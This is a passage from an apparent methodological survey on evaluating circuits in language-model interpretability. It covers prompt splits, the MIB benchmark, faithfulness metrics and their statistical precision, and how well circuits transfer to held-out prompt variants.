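### Keeping the choice out of the score

The direct remedy is to reserve a selection subset of the prompts. The researcher finds the smallest circuit that reaches 80% on the selection prompts, fixes it, and then runs it once on the evaluation prompts. The evaluation score may well be lower, at 77% for example, but enlarging the circuit until it passes would turn the evaluation subset into a second selection subset. Reserving selection prompts leaves fewer for finding and testing the circuit. Geng and colleagues accepted this tradeoff and kept separate prompts for validation and for the final test.

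Fixing a circuit's size in advance uses no prompts. Rai and colleagues describe the 80% rule, but in their main experiments they always keep the top 5% of edges. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as addition and recalling which object is in which box, and gave each variant 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing. With the size fixed, the scores can differ. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on its own test prompts, while the circuit for objects in boxes had only 0.60. Under the 80% rule, the second circuit would have been enlarged until it passed, so the two scores would have been much closer.

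A fixed size of 5% is arbitrary, and may be too large for one task and too small for another. A researcher who tries 2%, 5% and 10% on the test prompts before settling on 5% is also still using those prompts to select the circuit's size.

A third option is to test circuits of many sizes and combine their scores into one number, rather than choosing one size. This suits comparisons between search methods, which don't require a single final circuit. It is less helpful for studying one circuit in detail, because that requires choosing a size.

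### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The most fully worked-out design of this kind is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues. One of its two parts compares methods for finding circuits in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the name task (called indirect object identification in the benchmark), two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from an older test called ARC. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had already studied them heavily, and the last two because they hadn't. Improving methods on the same few tasks for years gradually selects methods that suit those tasks, and splitting the prompts within a task can't remove that effect.

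Each task has four sets of prompts. Researchers find circuits on the training set and tune their methods on the validation set. They can check their progress on a public test set as often as they like. The organisers keep the private test set, and researchers must upload finished circuits to get a score on it.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
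| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Science, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Science, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

For the name task, Mueller and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts per set, though each test set has only 1,000. They first divided 43 sentence templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four non-overlapping groups, then built each set from its own group. A circuit found on the training set is therefore tested only on new names and sentence templates, which makes the test harder than a random split of the same prompts would.

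Mueller and colleagues used the validation set to choose a setting for one method in the benchmark and to decide when to stop training another. The first method, uniform gradient sampling, learns a mask over the edges, and the setting controls how strongly training favours small circuits. They tried six values, from 0.01 down to 0.0000001, and chose 0.001 on validation prompts. The second method learns a fixed replacement activation for each component. They trained these activations on the training set, checked the error on the validation set every 50 steps, and stopped when it had not improved for 150 steps. With only a two-way split, they would have had to make both decisions using either the discovery prompts or the test prompts.

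Every prompt also comes with fixed counterfactuals. For circuits in the name task, a third name replaces the second mention of the repeated name, so "Nick and John … Nick offered a nail to" becomes "Nick and John … Bob offered a nail to". If the counterfactuals weren't fixed, a team could choose ones that suited its circuit, which would be a form of selection, and two teams might in effect be working on different tasks. In the multiple-choice task, a counterfactual that swaps one object for another takes the new object from the same set, so that objects from one set don't end up in another.

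### Scores over all circuit sizes

MIB asks for circuits of several sizes and calculates two measures from them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges, they are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness plotted against circuit size. A higher CPR is better, and it can exceed 1. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and a flat line at 1. Its best value is 0, which means the circuits match the full model at every size. Because the researcher reports the whole curve, a circuit can't pass a single threshold by luck.

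Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges), join the points with straight lines and calculate the area under them. To compare circuits made of different parts, they measure every circuit's size in edges. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and each of the $d$ numbers in its output counts as $1/d$ of those edges. This puts circuits made of whole components at a disadvantage, because each component takes up many of the edges allowed at a given size.

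Large circuits dominate the area because it is measured on a linear scale of circuit size, and half of that scale lies between the circuit with 50% of the edges and the full model. The 50% circuit has a weight of 0.40, the full model 0.25, the 20% circuit 0.20, and the six circuits with 5% or less only 0.07 combined. This is also why random circuits have a CPR of about 0.25 in the benchmark. They recover almost nothing at any size up to 50%, so the 0.25 comes from the full model.

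Integrating over circuit size hides how faithfulness varies with size, as two hypothetical methods show. One finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 5% and exactly 1 from 10% upwards. The other finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size below the full model. Both have a CMD of 0.07. A researcher who wants to understand a small circuit would much prefer the second method, but CMD barely distinguishes them. The average used by Vaidyanathan and colleagues suits that purpose better because it gives more weight to small circuits. Integrating over size removes one choice from the test but requires researchers to choose how much each size should count, and they need to make that choice before they see the scores too.

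When a benchmark scores circuits over all sizes, a team can still make other choices, such as trying twenty versions of its method and reporting the one with the best CPR. The benchmark therefore needs its validation set and private test set as much as it needs the integrals.

### Public and private scores

If researchers had tuned their methods to the public test set, public scores would tend to be better than private ones. Mueller and colleagues report both for their own collection of standard methods, and nearly all pairs of CMD scores are within 0.1 of each other. For attribution patching of edges with integrated gradients, each of the four models has the same CMD on both test sets of the name task, to two decimal places. This agreement is mainly evidence that the two sets are about equally hard and that nobody had fitted these methods closely to the public one. It is little evidence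 about the generalization gap, because neither set was used to find the circuits.

The CPR scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the hard science questions are an exception. The same method falls from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, and three other ways of attributing effects to edges fall from 0.82 to 0.26, from 0.80 to 0.31 and from 0.63 to 0.28. These private scores are close to the 0.25 of random circuits. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the falls, because each test set has 586 questions from the same source and the search used neither set. On the name task and arithmetic, these four methods show only one comparable fall, from 0.71 to 0.34, for attribution patching with average activations on Qwen-2.5. CMD on the science questions is almost unchanged, at 0.22 on both sets for integrated gradients, though this is weaker evidence because the benchmark ranks edges by magnitude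 for CMD and by signed score for CPR. A fault in the private runs seems more likely than a real difference between the two sets, so these figures are not a sound basis for conclusions about the methods.

Outside teams used the private sets in a competition built on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on three teams that entered eight methods for finding circuits. Each team uploaded either a score for every edge or nine circuits, ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model, so no team could choose only a size at which its method did well. The entries matched or beat the strongest existing methods. The best CPR scores came mostly from an ensemble that averages the edge scores of four methods, and the best CMD scores from the entry that dropped edges whose scores changed sign between resamples.

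Arad and colleagues describe all their results as private-test scores, but their scores for existing methods exactly match the public-test scores in the benchmark paper. Their entries and the existing methods may therefore have been tested on different prompts, which makes the comparison less secure. Using private-test scores throughout would narrow or reverse some of the entries' leads. On the name task with GPT-2, the ensemble has a CPR of 2.43 against 2.30 for exact patching, but the benchmark paper's private-test score for exact patching is 2.39, which cuts the lead from 0.13 to 0.04. On multiple choice with Qwen-2.5, the ensemble scores 1.19 against 1.16 for attribution patching with integrated gradients, but the older method's private-test score is 1.61, which would reverse the order.

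A private test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Every upload returns a score, and a team that revises its method after each one is using the private prompts for selection, though more slowly than with the public ones. Organisers can delay this by limiting uploads or withholding scores until a deadline.

### Splits in two studies of 2026

Most researchers study one task and don't have a benchmark's four sets. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* is a careful example of a two-way split. It looks for the circuit a model uses to predict whether a living agent or a lifeless cause comes next. After "The victim was examined by the", a model should predict a noun like "doctor", and after "The victim was blinded by the", something lifeless. The study kept 9,532 such pairs that fitted all four of its models. For each model, it then kept only the pairs that the model got right,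 which left between 4,300 and 4,734. From these it took pairs with a clear margin between the two kinds of noun, using 500 for discovery and the rest for evaluation.

To choose a circuit size, the paper tested circuits from 30 edges upwards and took the smallest with a faithfulness of at least 85%. That circuit had 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. Splitting the prompts into discovery and evaluation subsets leaves no third subset for choosing the size, so the 85% cannot be an independent measure of faithfulness, whichever subset was used. The scores also seem to bunch above the threshold, as expected when the threshold determines the size. The chosen circuits beat circuits of random edges by 85.6, 87.6, 87.9 and 93.5 percentage points, and these margins are close to the circuits' own scores because random edges restored almost nothing.

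Even so, the bias here is probably small, because the evaluation remainder can contain several thousand pairs and the study tried only twenty sizes above 300 edges, at increasing intervals. It also repeated the search on three different draws of 500 pairs. The circuits reached the same faithfulness at the same size each time and had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, which is good evidence that the search did not depend on a lucky draw of discovery prompts. Setting aside 500 of the remaining pairs to choose the size would also have addressed any bias in the threshold, with almost no drawback.

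*Mechanist* (2026) splits its data at a different stage. In its experiments on how language models represent beliefs, it used one dataset, built from 227 pairs of true and false statements, both to locate the mechanism and to check that it had a causal effect. It reserved a second dataset, built from 149 other statements, for testing interventions on the model. The causal check therefore has the same weakness as a faithfulness score on discovery prompts, but the intervention results do not, because none of the earlier steps used the 149 statements.

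## How many prompts each subset needs

Using more prompts for discovery makes the ranking of components more stable, but it leaves fewer for evaluation, which makes the test of the finished circuit less precise. Chance error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so quadrupling a subset only halves its error.

The table shows three ways to divide 232 prompts, assuming that the standard deviation of a component's effect equals its mean and that the faithfulness of single prompts has a standard deviation of 0.5.

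| Discovery prompts | Evaluation prompts | Error in a component's score | Error in the faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 116 | 9.3% of its mean | 0.046 |
| 174 | 58 | 7.6% of its mean | 0.066 |
| 209 | 23 | 6.9% of its mean | 0.104 |

Giving discovery 75% of the prompts instead of half cuts the error in the component's score by 18% but raises the error in the faithfulness score by 41%. This difference favours a larger evaluation subset. However, a poor ranking makes the circuit itself worse, while a small evaluation subset only leaves its quality uncertain. Noisy components need many more discovery prompts. If the standard deviation of a component's effect is five times its mean, as in the toy case, the error would still be 38% of the mean after 174 prompts.

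In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) used a single discovery prompt for each circuit, giving every prompt of the name task its own 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small. These circuits recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average. A circuit of the same size recovered about 65% when they averaged the edge scores over the whole dataset. They suggest that averaging dilutes edges that score highly on only a few prompts.

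A researcher can check whether the discovery subset is large enough by repeating the search on half of it. If the circuit barely changes, some of the discovery prompts would be more useful for evaluation, but the researcher has to move them there before the final search.

### The precision of a faithfulness score

If the faithfulness of single prompts has a standard deviation of $s$, the mean over $m$ evaluation prompts has a standard error of

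$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With 58 evaluation prompts and $s = 0.5$, the standard error is $0.5 / \sqrt{58}$, or about 0.066. A circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.75 reaches the usual 80% threshold if the estimate is too high by at least 0.05, which is 0.76 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 22% of the time. A circuit with a true faithfulness of 0.85 falls below the threshold equally often.

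| All prompts | Evaluation prompts (25%) | Standard error | 95% interval around a score of 0.80 | Chance that a true 0.75 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | 58 | 0.066 | 0.67 to 0.93 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.032 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 6% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.1% |

The standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption, but results from Rai and colleagues allow a rough check. They drew pairs of bootstrap samples from test sets of 200 prompts, computed the same circuit's faithfulness on both samples, and recorded the difference that only 5% of pairs exceeded. Across 49 combinations of model and task variant, this difference had a median of 0.056 and ranged from 0.013 for an arithmetic variant to 0.219 for a variant of the task about objects in boxes.

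If the errors follow a normal curve, these figures correspond to standard deviations per prompt of about 0.29 at the median and 0.07 to 1.1 across the range. The assumed 0.5 is somewhat cautious for a typical task but too low for the noisiest. With 58 prompts, a circuit with a true score of 0.75 would have a 9% chance of passing at the median standard deviation and a 37% chance at the highest. Keeping that chance to 5% takes about 90 evaluation prompts if the standard deviation is 0.29 and about 270 if it is 0.5.

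The generalization gap is harder to measure than faithfulness because it is the difference between two uncertain scores. With 174 discovery prompts and 58 evaluation prompts, its standard error is roughly 0.5 × √(1/174 + 1/58), or 0.076, so a gap of 0.06 would be indistinguishable from zero. Comparing two circuits is easier if both run on the same evaluation prompts, because their scores then share much of their error. If their per-prompt scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.042, compared with 0.093 if each circuit had its own 58 prompts.

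### Prompts with small denominators

These calculations assume that no single prompt has much influence on the mean, but a prompt whose denominator is close to zero can dominate it. Suppose 57 of the 58 evaluation prompts score 0.85 and the other scores −4.0. That one prompt lowers the mean from 0.85 to 0.77, so the circuit fails the threshold, and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.64.

More prompts don't always solve this. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit for the name task. They measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovered, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A single prompt at 20,000% would add about 20 percentage points to the mean of 1,000 prompts.

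Such prompts count for much less in a ratio of means than in a mean of ratios. Let $c_i$ be the circuit's logit difference on prompt $i$ minus that of the fully ablated model, and let $g_i$ be the same quantity for the full model. The two averages are

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{c_i}{g_i}, \qquad \text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

The ratio of means is also a weighted average of the single ratios, with each ratio weighted by its denominator $g_i$. Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios gave the name circuit a substantially higher score than the ratio of means. Nikankin and colleagues use the mean of ratios. The choice of method may matter more for their picture tasks than for their text tasks, because their models are usually less accurate on pictures and may separate the two answers less clearly.

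Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means because it tests what the search looks for. The search averages scores over prompts, so it looks for the edges that best explain the summed behaviour. They also argue that extreme ratios are a poor guide to a circuit's quality. The ratios were worst on prompts with small denominators, but the raw difference between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with large ones. Importance is also spread over more edges on the prompts with small denominators, so a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of it, which partly explains the poor ratios.

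Miller and colleagues worry more about the variation. In their tests, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and they argue that a good circuit should match the model on individual prompts as well as on average. A few tiny denominators can explain the extreme scores, but not such a wide spread in the middle half. The ratio of means is therefore the better main score, but researchers should also report the spread across prompts.

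### Faithfulness on general question sets

Small denominators are a bigger problem on general question sets than on tasks designed for circuit discovery. Wu and Barez studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and again found a separate circuit for each question. Their counterfactual replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeps the options, so the model may still prefer the right one. They measured this preference as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

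| Marketing question | Full model | Full model on the counterfactual | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question B, the model preferred the right answer more strongly without the question than with it, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was negative. The circuit's preference was weaker than the model's with or without the question, yet its faithfulness was above 1. On the name task, faithfulness mostly stayed between 0 and 1. On the astronomy questions, average faithfulness still fluctuated widely as the circuits grew, even over all 152 questions, nearly three times as many prompts as in the 58-prompt case.

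Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF). If $f$ is the ordinary faithfulness on a prompt, then

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(|1-f|,\,1\right)$$

Faithfulness values of 0.8 and 1.2 both become an NDF of 0.8, and any value below 0 or above 2 becomes 0. One prompt can therefore change a mean over 58 prompts by at most 1/58, or 0.017. But errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, so a circuit that scores 0.7 on half the prompts and 1.3 on the other half has a mean faithfulness of 1.0 and a mean NDF of 0.7. Random circuits scored 0.1 to 0.2 on the exam questions instead of 0, so an NDF of 0.8 does not mean a faithfulness of 80%.

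The ratio of means also fails if the denominator is small for the task as a whole. Rai and colleagues had to exclude one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the full and ablated models scored almost the same on a task variant about coloured boxes. Two bootstrap estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness on that variant could differ by about 1.2. A counterfactual that changes the model's answer more strongly would be a better remedy than more prompts of the same kind, which would help little.

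Researchers can also drop individual prompts with small denominators. The denominator depends only on the full and ablated models, so they can set the cut-off before they find a circuit and apply it to both subsets. The result then holds only for prompts on which the model clearly distinguishes the two answers.

### Working with few prompts

If more prompts are hard to obtain, a researcher can repeat the split. For example, they could divide 232 prompts at random 20 times, each time finding a new circuit on 174 of them and testing it on the other 58. The spread of the 20 scores shows how much the result depends on the division. Their mean varies less than a single score, but the evaluation subsets overlap, so dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √20 would overstate the mean's precision.

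*K*-fold cross-validation uses each prompt for testing once. With five folds, the researcher divides the 232 prompts into groups of 46 or 47, finds a circuit on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every group has been the test group. All 232 prompts then contribute to the final score, and its standard error falls from 0.066 to about 0.033. The second figure is approximate because the five searches share many of their prompts. If the researcher also chooses a circuit size, they have to choose it using only the four discovery groups each time.

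Cross-validation tests the search procedure rather than one fixed circuit, because the five folds can produce five different circuits and the score is an average over them. If the researcher then runs the search on all 232 prompts to obtain a final circuit, no unused prompts remain to test it. The cross-validation score is still a reasonable estimate of the final circuit's faithfulness, especially if the five circuits are nearly identical. A researcher who wants to study one circuit in detail has more reason to keep a single evaluation subset.

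A bootstrap interval measures the uncertainty in a fixed circuit's score. The researcher draws 58 prompts with replacement from the 58 evaluation prompts, recomputes the faithfulness, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The model doesn't need to be run again, since the three logit differences for each prompt are already available. The method works for both the ratio of means and the mean of ratios, but it can't show the effect of a rare extreme prompt that isn't among the 58.

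Anyone who reruns the whole search on bootstrap samples, as Méloux and colleagues did, should split the prompts before resampling so that copies of the same prompt can't end up in both subsets.

### Keeping only stable edges

Bootstrap samples can also improve the search. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* found that 9.1% of edges changed sign across ten samples for the name task on GPT-2, and 6.5% for multiple choice on Qwen-2.5. Its filter computes the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of an edge's scores across $\tau = 10$ bootstrap samples, and keeps the edge if the interval

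$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies entirely on one side of a fixed threshold.

This interval is about three times too narrow because it divides $\sigma_e$ by √10. The spread $\sigma_e$ across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error of the edge's score. With a threshold of zero, roughly half of all edges with no true effect would pass, instead of the 5% expected from a 95% interval. Drawing more bootstrap samples would narrow the interval further without adding information about new prompts.

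On the validation prompts, even this lenient filter raised CPR, which rewards circuits that perform the task well, in all six combinations of model and task. For the name task, CPR rose from 2.93 to 3.19 on GPT-2 and from 2.26 to 2.62 on Qwen-2.5. But CMD, the distance from the full model's behaviour, became worse in four of the six combinations, and for the name task on Qwen-2.5 it rose from 0.03 to 0.28. The filter is therefore better suited to finding edges that help with a task than to reproducing everything the model does. For CMD, the team chose a method that left out the filter and reserved a minimum share of each circuit for edges with positive scores.

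The gains also shrank on new prompts. For CPR, the team combined the filter with a method that chooses all the edges together instead of one at a time. This beat the standard method by an average of 0.15 on the validation prompts but only 0.02 on the public test prompts, where it did worse in two of the six cases. The team had used the validation prompts to choose its methods, so some of the lead on those prompts was probably luck.

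### What to report

A paper should give the number of prompts in each subset after filtering, and the random seeds for the split and for any random choice of counterfactuals. It should also give the circuit's score on both the discovery and evaluation subsets, with an interval for the evaluation score, and state whether that score is a mean of ratios or a ratio of means. Publishing the three logit differences for every prompt would let readers calculate the score the other way and see whether a few prompts dominate it.

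For the 58-prompt case, a report might give a faithfulness of 0.86 on 174 discovery prompts and 0.80 on 58 evaluation prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.93 for the evaluation score. A reader could then see that the circuit's faithfulness may well be below the 80% threshold, and that there are too few prompts to tell whether the gap of 0.06 is real.

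## How different the held-out prompts should be

If all the prompts share a feature, such as the correct name appearing first, a random split cannot show whether the circuit depends on it. To test this, researchers need held-out prompts that differ from the discovery prompts in a planned way.

### Four grades of held-out prompt

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit using sentences like "Anna and Paul were in the kitchen. Paul handed a cup to", all made by filling one template with names, places and objects from fixed lists. The right answer is always the name that appears first. The table shows four steps away from these sentences, each of which keeps the earlier changes.

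| Held-out prompts | Example | What a drop in faithfulness can expose | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draws | "Maria and Tom were in the garden. Tom handed a book to" | Components that scored well by luck | Anything that all the prompts share |
| New words | "Ingrid and Omar were in the orchard. Omar handed a lantern to" | Components tied to particular names or objects | Name order and sentence structure |
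| New templates | "After Omar and Ingrid reached the orchard, Omar handed a lantern to" | Reliance on word order, position or phrasing | Other forms of the task |
| New variants | "After Omar and Ingrid reached the orchard, Ingrid sat down. Omar handed a lantern to" | A circuit that covers only some forms of the task | Forms that nobody thought to include |

When the held-out sentences are new draws, all their words also occur in the discovery subset, and only the combinations are new. Some will differ from a discovery sentence by a single word. Using new words avoids this overlap. Mueller and colleagues went further in their benchmark, where the test sets have both new names and new templates.

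If each component of a circuit belongs to a token position, a researcher who tests the circuit on a new template has to match positions in the new sentence to positions in the old one, for example by pairing the second mention of the repeated name in each. Otherwise the circuit will fail simply because its components are in the wrong place.

The boundary between a template and a variant is a matter of judgement. Roughly, a new template changes the wording around a problem, while a new variant changes the problem itself. In the last example both names occur twice, so the model can no longer find the answer by discarding the repeated name.

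A drop in scores on held-out prompts is hard to explain if those prompts differ from the selection prompts in several ways. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports circuits in a Qwen model for seven tasks with a cyclic order, such as weekdays and musical notes. All seven passed the study's criterion on the selection prompts, but only three stayed above 0.80 on held-out prompts. Selecting circuits by a threshold would cause part of the drop, and any difference in wording could add to it. Separate scores for new draws from the same templates and for new templates would show how much each contributes.

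### One circuit on many kinds of sentence

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested a single circuit at nearly every grade. The circuit, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, helps the model choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "The key to the cabinet". They chose the components partly by hand, using 400 pairs of such sentences, and tested the circuit on 192 other pairs with the same small vocabulary.

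Their measure, sufficiency, works the other way round from faithfulness. They replace only the circuit's activations with those from the matching sentence about "keys". A score of 100% means that this shifts the model's preference towards "are" as much as changing the subject of the sentence would.

| Held-out sentences | Grade | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Same template and vocabulary | New draws | 83% |
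| 13 new subjects | New words | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verb forms | New words | 85% |
| A relative clause after the subject (two kinds) | New templates | 80% and 89% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | New template | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | New words and templates | 82% |
| An adverb just before the verb | New template | 42% |

The circuit passes in every row except the last. In that row, the intact model preferred the right verb form by 3.70 in log-probability, slightly more than the 3.48 without an adverb. Changing the subject moved this preference to −3.87, while replacing the circuit's activations reduced it to 0.56, so the circuit accounted for (3.70 − 0.56) / (3.70 + 3.87), or about 42%, of the change caused by the new subject. The model was still good at agreement but relied less on the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last neurons may work only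 when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

The adverb was one of six small changes to the original template, and scores on the other five were between 81% and 88%. Averaging the scores for all six and the unchanged template would have given 78%, which looks like a mild decline instead of one clear failure. The problem didn't show up in the 80 Wikipedia sentences either, presumably because few of them had an adverb in that position.

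### Sentences that break a circuit

Two studies from 2024 had already tested the GPT-2 name circuit on difficult sentences. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a simple procedure that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added mentions of the right name, as in "Anna and Paul were in the kitchen. Anna was happy. Paul handed a cup to". The procedure should fail on this sentence because both names occur twice. They ran the circuit on 200 sentences of each kind and divided its logit difference by the full model's.

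| Mentions of the right name | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness | Faithfulness with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.79 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. In the original sentences only "Paul" is repeated, so the circuit's repetition-detecting heads take input only from the second "Paul", and the test disables the paths from all other words. The circuit therefore cannot detect that "Anna" is also repeated, and it keeps suppressing "Paul". The intact model detects both repetitions, and its prediction becomes less certain. Nainani and colleagues call the circuit's shortcut "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the repeated name. A researcher who measured only the circuit's accuracy would have thought that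 it generalised perfectly.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, kept to the original kind of sentence but looked for the worst cases instead of the average. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the activations for ablation, and measured how far the circuit's output probabilities diverged from the model's in each of the million combinations. For the name circuit, the mean divergence was 5.2 and the worst was 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The "greater-than" circuit held up much better, with a mean of 2.1 and a maximum of 5.3. Even in its ten worst cases, it gave the model's most likely answer.

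These divergences are probably higher than an ordinary test would give. The ablation activations came from sentences with different objects and places as well as different names, so the circuit had to carry more information than the choice between two names. But the pattern in the worst cases still suggests which new words or variants to test next.

A search for bad cases needs a fairly large evaluation subset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the worst of 59 independent prompts has a 95% chance of being at least as bad as the 95th percentile of all prompts, since 1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup> is about 0.95. A subset of 58 prompts is just about enough. For the same chance of reaching the 99th percentile, the subset needs 299 prompts.

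Prompts that the model gets wrong are another hard case. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that most of the circuits it tested reproduce a model's correct answers much better than the specific wrong answers it gives. Researchers often remove the prompts a model gets wrong before splitting the data, so neither subset can show this weakness.

### Transfer between variants of four tasks

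Rai and colleagues studied transfer on a larger scale in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used their 32 task variants, each with 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts. In the name task, they added a third person, reversed the names, used the passive or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In the box task, where a prompt lists which object is in which box and includes a question about one box, they varied the number of boxes, the position of the box in question and how the boxes were labelled. The other tasks were addition, in symbols or in words, and continuing a repeated sequence.

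They tested each variant's circuit on other variants that differed in one respect. They left out tasks that a model could not do well enough, so only Llama was tested on addition, and GPT-2 was not tested on boxes. If $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$ and $D_j$ is the test set of variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. This compares two circuits on the same prompts, so a variant that is simply harder does not count against the circuit from elsewhere. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. For each variant, they used the difference between bootstrap samples described earlier, and the larger of the two variants' values is the floor.

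| Task | Variants | Pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 7 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 17 | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. The box task dominates the total, but results on the other tasks were also mixed. Of their 35 pairs, 15 transferred in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither.

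Asking about a different box can make a large difference to a circuit's faithfulness. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 lists of eight boxes. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on such questions had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first box had 0.27. Rai and colleagues report 0.93 in their text for the first-box circuit on first-box questions, but their full results show 0.80. The model correctly answered 96% of questions about the first box and 99% of those about the seventh, so it had no general difficulty with later boxes.

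In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, against 0.80 for the first-box circuit. The rule counts this as a successful transfer because the score did not fall, although 1.22 is slightly further than 0.80 from the full model's score of 1. The circuit for lists of eight boxes overshot even more, scoring 1.98 on lists of two. The 43 two-way transfers therefore show that the circuits did not lose performance, which is a weaker result than matching the model.

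The same rule can also count an improvement as a failure. On questions about the third box, the third-box circuit scored 1.08 and the eighth-box circuit scored 0.96, which is closer to 1. This pair is one of seven that transferred in neither direction. Three of the others fell short by less than 0.08 in one direction. The remaining three are more convincing failures: names and letters in GPT-2, names and letters in Llama, and the first and eighth boxes in Llama. In GPT-2, for example, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

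Many pairs transferred in only one direction, and a poor circuit can produce that result. Qwen2.5's circuit for lists of three boxes scored 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuit for four boxes scored 0.90 on those same prompts. On lists of four, the three-box circuit scored 0.47 and the four-box circuit scored 0.73. This looks more like a failure to find a good circuit using the three-box prompts than a difference in how the model handles three boxes and four.

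The noise floor is calculated by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so it cannot show whether the search for the circuit failed. Another 600 discovery prompts from the same variant could have produced a different circuit. Circuits that Rai and colleagues found on separate halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58. A stricter control would be to find two circuits on separate samples of each variant and measure how well each transfers to the other's test prompts. Differences between variants would then also have to exceed the loss from transfer within a variant.

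### Overfitting or another mechanism

A circuit may fail on new prompts because the researcher overfitted it to the discovery prompts, in which case the researcher needs a more varied discovery subset. Alternatively, the model may solve the new prompts by another mechanism. The circuit is then still correct for the kind of prompts it was found on, and the researcher needs a separate circuit for the new ones.

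Neither explanation is needed if the model cannot do the task on the new prompts. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that when a circuit did not transfer to a new way of writing a problem, the model's arithmetic ability did not transfer either. The full model's accuracy and logit difference on the new prompts are therefore the first things to check. The model still did well on Yao and colleagues' sentences with an adverb, so the failure there was a fault or limit of the circuit.

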